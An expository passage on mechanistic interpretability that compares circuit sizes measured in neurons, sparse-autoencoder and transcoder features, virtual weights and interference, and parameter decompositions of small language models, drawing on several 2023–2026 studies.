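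Other tasks need far more neurons. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict missing amino acids in proteins. The task was to fill a gap in a segment that occurs twice in the protein, sometimes with differences between the two copies. They found a circuit of attention heads and whole MLPs, then kept only the highest-ranked neurons in each of those MLPs. In the larger model, about 3% of the neurons per layer recovered most of the circuit's performance. In repeated searches, 3,394 neurons ranked highly, which is 1.7% of the model's total.

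Each point on this curve keeps the same percentage of neurons from every layer, so it may include weak neurons from one layer and leave out stronger ones from another. Ranking the neurons from all layers together might reduce the number needed, although scores from different layers can be hard to compare.

### Circuits for a single prompt

A circuit for one prompt can be much smaller than a circuit for a whole task. In the seven-neuron cluster described earlier, only three neurons are active on the input a = b = 0, so zero-ablating the other four changes nothing. Other inputs activate different neurons, and the whole task uses all seven. With mean ablation, even the single-input circuit could be larger, because setting an inactive neuron to its average makes it active.

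Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, searched for single-prompt circuits in a language model designed to have them. The model has five layers of 8,192 neurons, and each layer keeps only its eight largest activations at any position. They trained it on short children's stories and chose 16 prompts for which the model gave the expected next word a probability of at least 80%. One prompt is "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", where the expected next word is "eat".

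The search added neurons one at a time, up to a limit of 50. For 15 of the 16 prompts it found a circuit that kept at least 95% of the word's probability with all other neurons set to zero. These circuits had between 3 and 49 neurons, with a median of 12. The table compares this size with the number of neurons whose removal cut the probability to 20% of its original value or less:

| Next word | Neurons to keep 95% | Neurons to remove for 20% |
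|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 11 |
| table | 19 | 4 |
| chase | 13 | 39 |
| door | 49 | 27 |
| paper | over 50 | 18 |
| mirror | 3 | over 50 |

The number of neurons needed to reproduce a prediction can be much smaller or larger than the number that must be removed to destroy it. Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but removing them leaves 90.5% of the probability because other neurons support the same word. Removing four neurons is enough to destroy the prediction of "table", but reproducing it takes 19.

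The median of 12 applies to confident predictions, and a threshold based on probability is much looser for these. The model gives "mirror" a probability of 99.9%. A circuit could lose about 4 nats of log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "mirror" divided by that of all other words) and still keep 95% of that probability. For "chase", with a probability of 81.5%, it could lose only about 0.25 nats. But some confident predictions still need larger circuits. The model gives "door" an equally high probability, and its circuit needs 49 neurons.

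Korznikov and colleagues also removed 11 random neurons from the "eat" prompt, which left 99.8% of the probability. This comparison is easy to pass because few neurons are active. The prompt has about ten tokens, and at most about 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons are active anywhere in it, so 11 random neurons would all be inactive about nine times in ten. Choosing randomly among the active neurons would test the search much better.

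Single-prompt circuits can also be large. Arora and colleagues traced a model's answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons. That is more than the roughly 200 they needed for the whole agreement task, but they used a different criterion here, counting every neuron whose estimated effect was at least 0.5% of the total of the five highest logits. From these neurons, they picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups.

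One neuron from the group for naming a capital had a similar effect on other prompts. Changing its activation alone switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. A neuron can therefore have a consistent role across a task, but finding it on one prompt doesn't show that it does.

### What a search can establish

Finding a sufficient set of 18 neurons proves that the smallest sufficient set has at most 18, for the chosen task, ablation and threshold, but some set of 17 might also be sufficient. Yao and colleagues say that they don't claim their own circuit is the smallest or best possible.

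Checking every smaller set is rarely feasible, because even a layer of 512 neurons contains about 3 × 10²⁰ sets of ten. Most searches therefore add or remove neurons one at a time, and such a search can stop too early. If two neurons cancel each other out, removing either one alone does damage, so the search keeps both, even though removing them together would do no damage.

The number of necessary neurons can give a lower bound on the size of a sufficient set. If the model fails without a particular neuron, and no other neuron counteracts it, then every sufficient set must include that neuron. In a redundant model, this bound may be far too low to be useful. The hand-built network with 512 random neurons probably has no individually necessary neuron, which would make the bound zero, yet the smallest number of random neurons known to give over 95% accuracy is 256.

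## One-layer language models and the limits of the neuron as a unit

Counting the neurons in a circuit is most useful when we can explain what each neuron does. In the modular-addition model, waves at a single frequency describe most of the neurons. In language models, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It belongs to a one-layer language model with 512 ReLU neurons and a width of 128. The modular-addition model has the same width and number of neurons, so the size of the MLP doesn't explain the difference.

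### Why neurons in language models have several meanings

One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A feature here is a property of the text, such as being in Korean. For example, four neurons form six pairs, so they could represent six features if each feature activated a different pair. Each neuron would belong to three pairs, so it would seem to respond to three unrelated things. The output weights could still distinguish the features. If neurons 1 and 2 each add 1 to a token's logit and neurons 3 and 4 each subtract 1, the logit rises by 2 when neurons 1 and 2 are the active pair and doesn't rise for any other pair.

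This works only if the features rarely occur together. If the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 are active at once, all four neurons are on, just as they would be if 1–3 and 2–4 were active together. Text suits superposition because most features are absent most of the time. For example, a passage of Korean seldom contains an HTTP request. Modular addition doesn't suit it, because the model studied by Nanda and colleagues needs only five frequencies and uses all five on every input, so sharing neurons between frequencies would always cause confusion.

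A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common, never occur together, and each determine a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two:

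```
on for A only:    loss = ¼ · 0 + ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82
on for A and B:   loss = ln 2             ≈ 0.69
```

Training therefore favours neurons with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues also trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that changing the architecture would not solve the problem and looked for better units of analysis in models that were already trained.

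### Learned features in place of neurons

Their method was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the neurons' activations N from a larger set of features, few of which are active at once:

```
f  = ReLU( W_e (N − b_d) + b_e )        feature activations
N' = W_d f + b_d                        reconstructed neuron activations

training loss = mean squared error of N' + λ Σ_i f_i
```

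The penalty λ keeps most features at zero. Each column of W_d is a unit vector over the 512 neurons that gives one feature's direction. Multiplying that column by the neuron-logit map W_L gives the feature's effect on the logits, ignoring the final layer normalisation. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

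One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in this way. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and it had just one, so an analyst looking only at neurons would have missed the feature.

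To compare typical features with typical neurons, one of the researchers scored 162 of them on how well he could explain each one, without knowing which were features. The median score out of 14 was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. This is a small sample with one judge, but a language model also did better on features when predicting activations from written explanations.

Bricken and colleagues then measured how much of the MLP's effect the 4,096 features capture. They replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compared the damage to that of zero-ablating the whole MLP:

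```
recovered = 1 − (L_reconstructed − L_full) / (L_zeroed − L_full) = 79%
```

Replacing the activations therefore causes 21% of the increase in loss that removing the MLP would cause. This figure depends on using zero ablation. If mean ablation raised the loss only half as much, the same autoencoder would recover 58% instead of 79%. The 79% counts every feature, whether or not a person can explain it, so it doesn't measure how much of the MLP people understand.

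The autoencoder with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. Larger autoencoders also split features into narrower ones. The autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The number of features therefore depends partly on the size of the autoencoder, and Bricken and colleagues suspect there may be no single correct number.

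Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and looked for matching features. The Arabic features in the two models were active on nearly the same tokens (a correlation of 0.91), but their effects on the logits had a correlation of only 0.23. Both raised the logits of Arabic tokens, but their many small effects on other tokens hardly agreed. The researchers attributed these small effects to interference, meaning that a feature affects some tokens only because it shares neurons with other features.

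Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call interference a central issue for describing a model's circuits in general rather than just explaining single examples. A list of a feature's largest weights describes its role poorly if many of those weights are by-products of interference.

### One small model as 331 million weights

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* looks for such by-products in the 2.9-million-parameter model from the ACETYLCHOLINE example. Turner and colleagues replaced its 1,024 neurons with a transcoder. This is a network that takes the MLP's input, converts it into sparse features and predicts the MLP's output. An autoencoder's features still depend on the neurons for their activations, so they don't explain which inputs activate them. A transcoder computes its features directly from the residual stream, so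 one can trace them back to tokens:

```
f          = JumpReLU( W_enc x1 + b_enc )
MLP output = W_dec f + b_dec + e
```

JumpReLU keeps a value if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The last term, e, is the transcoder's error. The transcoder has 4,096 features, and W_enc and W_dec replace W_in and W_out.

Turner and colleagues then multiplied out the matrices between every pair of endpoints. This produces six families of virtual weights. W_E here has 5,120 columns, one for each of the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and each of the four heads has its own weights:

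| Virtual weights | Product | Number (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | W_U W_E | 21.0 |
| Tokens to features | W_enc W_E | 21.0 |
| Features to logits | W_U W_dec | 16.8 |
| Tokens through heads to logits | W_U W_O W_V W_E | 83.9 |
| Tokens through heads to features | W_enc W_O W_V W_E | 83.9 |
| Attention scores between tokens | W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. Most families have counterparts in the arithmetic models. The first is the direct path's table, the third corresponds to the neuron-logit map, and the fifth is the head-neuron map with features instead of neurons.

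The expanded model gives exactly the same logits as the original, but only because Turner and colleagues add the transcoder's error back at every token. They don't report how large this error is, and their scores for individual weights don't cover it. If the transcoder missed a fifth of the MLP's effect, as the 2023 autoencoder did, the weights would not explain that fifth.

They also don't report ablating a whole path, such as the MLP skip, so readers can't compare its importance here with the figures for modular addition. Their closest experiment is pruning each family separately.

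### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues gave each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. The estimate is half the variance of the changes the weight makes to the logits, with each token weighted by its output probability. Adding a constant to every logit therefore has no effect on the estimate, and changes to improbable tokens have very little. Plain centring over the output tokens also removes the constant, but it doesn't discount improbable tokens.

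For a weight w into a single logit j, with source activation s (1 if the source token is present and 0 otherwise, in the direct path), the scores are:

```
effectiveness = ½ w² · average of  s² p_j (1 − p_j)

helpfulness   = average of  ln( 1 − p_j (1 − exp(−s w)) ) + s w y_j

where y_j = 1 if j is the correct next token, and 0 otherwise
```

Suppose one weight adds 0.5 to the logit of a token whose probability is 20%, and another adds 1.5 to the logit of a token whose probability is 0.001%. When the source token is present, the first weight has an effectiveness of 0.02 and the second about 0.00001. The second weight is three times as large but has roughly 1/1,800 of the effect.

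The weight from "IN" to "utions" must be harmful under the formula for helpfulness. Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, y_j is always 0 and only the logarithm remains. The logarithm is always negative for a positive weight, so removing the weight lowers the loss every time "IN" occurs. The harm is tiny because other paths already make "utions" very unlikely.

For small weights, the two scores have a simple relationship:

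```
helpfulness ≈ effectiveness + w · average of s (y_j − p_j)
```

The last average is zero if the model gives token j the right average probability when the source is active. In that case, every weight with any effect is helpful. A positive weight can be harmful only if the model overestimates the token in those contexts. Training could correct such errors one by one if it could set each virtual weight separately, but it can't, because all 331 million weights are products of a few million numbers.

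### What large weights reveal

The large weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of by size, "T" came first and "E", the correct answer in ACETYLCHOLINE, came second. The other top tokens were also plausible continuations in capitals.

A feature's largest weights sometimes favour the right tokens. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, they favour pieces of Chinese characters. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and similar languages, but its largest weights favour Arabic script. Sorting that feature's weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list but leaves some harmful weights near the top.

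Cancellation can hide what a feature does even when every weight is correct. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in blocks of program code. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, and its weight from the line-break token is small. The positions have little net effect, because their effect through the attention skip nearly cancels their effect through the heads. The feature depends on the heads to detect nearby code. It responds to line breaks and not to spaces because the tokens for spaces have strongly negative weights, so the feature needs much more input from the heads to activate on a space. The attention skip sets a threshold, as it does in the modular-addition model, but here the threshold changes with the current token.

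Across the whole model, the most effective weights are nearly all helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The harmful weights were mixed with helpful ones at moderate levels of effectiveness.

### How far pruning goes

Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. The full model has a loss of 3.38 nats, compared to 8.32 for uniform guessing.

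| Weights kept | Number kept | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The results summary rounds the last increase to 0.1. Removing weights by size instead did far more damage at every pruning level. Performance was much worse with only 1% of the weights left, which is about the number of parameters in the original model. Pruning therefore makes the expanded model much smaller but still leaves far more weights than anyone could inspect.

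A better score might not help much, because many of the weights seem to be useful. Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens. About 48% had a positive average, but noise would make about half of useless weights look helpful. Tens of per cent were still helpful when counting only statistically significant cases, which corresponds to tens of millions of weights in the whole model.

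An estimated 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. But 2.4% is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate also treats the weights as independent, although their effects could change when many are removed at once.

Turner and colleagues think the problem is the choice of units. Each weight connects individual tokens, so a rule such as "a word ending is followed by the start of a new word" needs a separate weight for every pair of tokens. Units for languages or parts of speech might express the same rule with far fewer weights. Some of their transcoder's features are also polysemantic, and the four heads probably are too.

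### Neurons and learned features in larger models

By 2026, there was also evidence that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora and colleagues found that circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B need about as many neurons as learned features to reach the same faithfulness and completeness. Earlier comparisons had favoured features because they used the MLP's output coordinates and the older method of estimating effects, both of which make circuits larger.

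This result is compatible with the 2023 scores because the two studies measured different things. Arora and colleagues counted how many neurons a task requires, while Bricken and colleagues asked whether a person could explain everything a neuron responds to. A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and Korean text could belong to a small, accurate circuit for English verbs, and a test on English sentences wouldn't reveal its response to Korean. The models also differ. Llama's MLP multiplies two sets of values instead of applying ReLU, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this design may allow more features without making the activations less sparse.

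Analyzing neurons requires no second network, so there is no reconstruction error, and an analyst can follow the same neurons throughout training. Learned features are easier to describe, but they leave part of the MLP's output unexplained and can change with the size of the autoencoder. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Neurons are therefore a good choice for finding what matters on a narrow task, but a worse one for describing what a component does on all text.

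### Splitting the parameters instead

Another option is to split the weight matrices themselves. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their research, at the company Goodfire, writes each matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

```
W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ
```

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input (V_c) and produces one direction in its output (U_c). Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. Splitting W_in into neurons is a special case, in which each U_c is a single neuron and V_c is that neuron's row of weights. The new method also allows a subcomponent to affect many neurons or span several attention heads.

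A second network estimates how important each piece is at each position in the text. Training pushes these estimates down, but also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unimportant pieces is weakened or removed. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the output as much as possible. Two pieces that cancel each other both count as important, because removing only one would change the output.

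This rule should also prevent features from splitting. If the method split one real mechanism into many narrow pieces and marked only one as important on each input, switching some of the others back on would distort the output. When Braun and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed about the same, while the number of transcoder features grew as more were allowed.

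The main decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 are important at an average position. The table shows the loss when the model runs on the pieces without Δ. Its last column gives the share of the original training computation at which the model had reached the same loss:

| Pieces kept | Loss | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
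| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column helps show whether small increases in loss matter. Here an increase of about 0.01 nats corresponds to losing the last 18% of training, so the 0.01-nat increase that Turner and colleagues found after pruning 70% of their model's weights may not be negligible, although the two models are very different.

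Braun and colleagues also show that a small sufficient circuit can be misleading. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. With only six pieces of the model active, the probability rises to 90%. Their roles make intuitive sense, since some carry information that the princess is female and others detect a verb that a pronoun often follows. But when an optimiser chose which of the other pieces to switch back on, and by how much, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six pieces can produce the answer, but the full model also needs others to suppress competing predictions. A search that allowed for this interference found 150 pieces, and even with these active, the optimiser could lower the probability to 44%.

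The circuits that Korznikov and colleagues found for single prompts passed only the easier test, in which every other neuron is set to zero. The decomposition isn't fully robust either. The worst combination of unimportant pieces found with 20 steps of optimisation changed the output by 0.83 nats of divergence, and the worst found with 320 steps changed it by 40 nats. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, but this doesn't settle how much robustness is enough.

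The pieces have an advantage over transcoders in that they add up to the model's real weights once Δ is included, and the same method works for both attention and the MLP. They also gave a lower loss for the same number of active units when each method used its usual training objective, but not when the objectives were matched.

Braun and colleagues did not split the embedding and unembedding matrices. In Turner and colleagues' one-layer model, these matrices hold nearly three quarters of the parameters. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is a product of only these two matrices, so splitting just the attention and MLP matrices would leave it unchanged.
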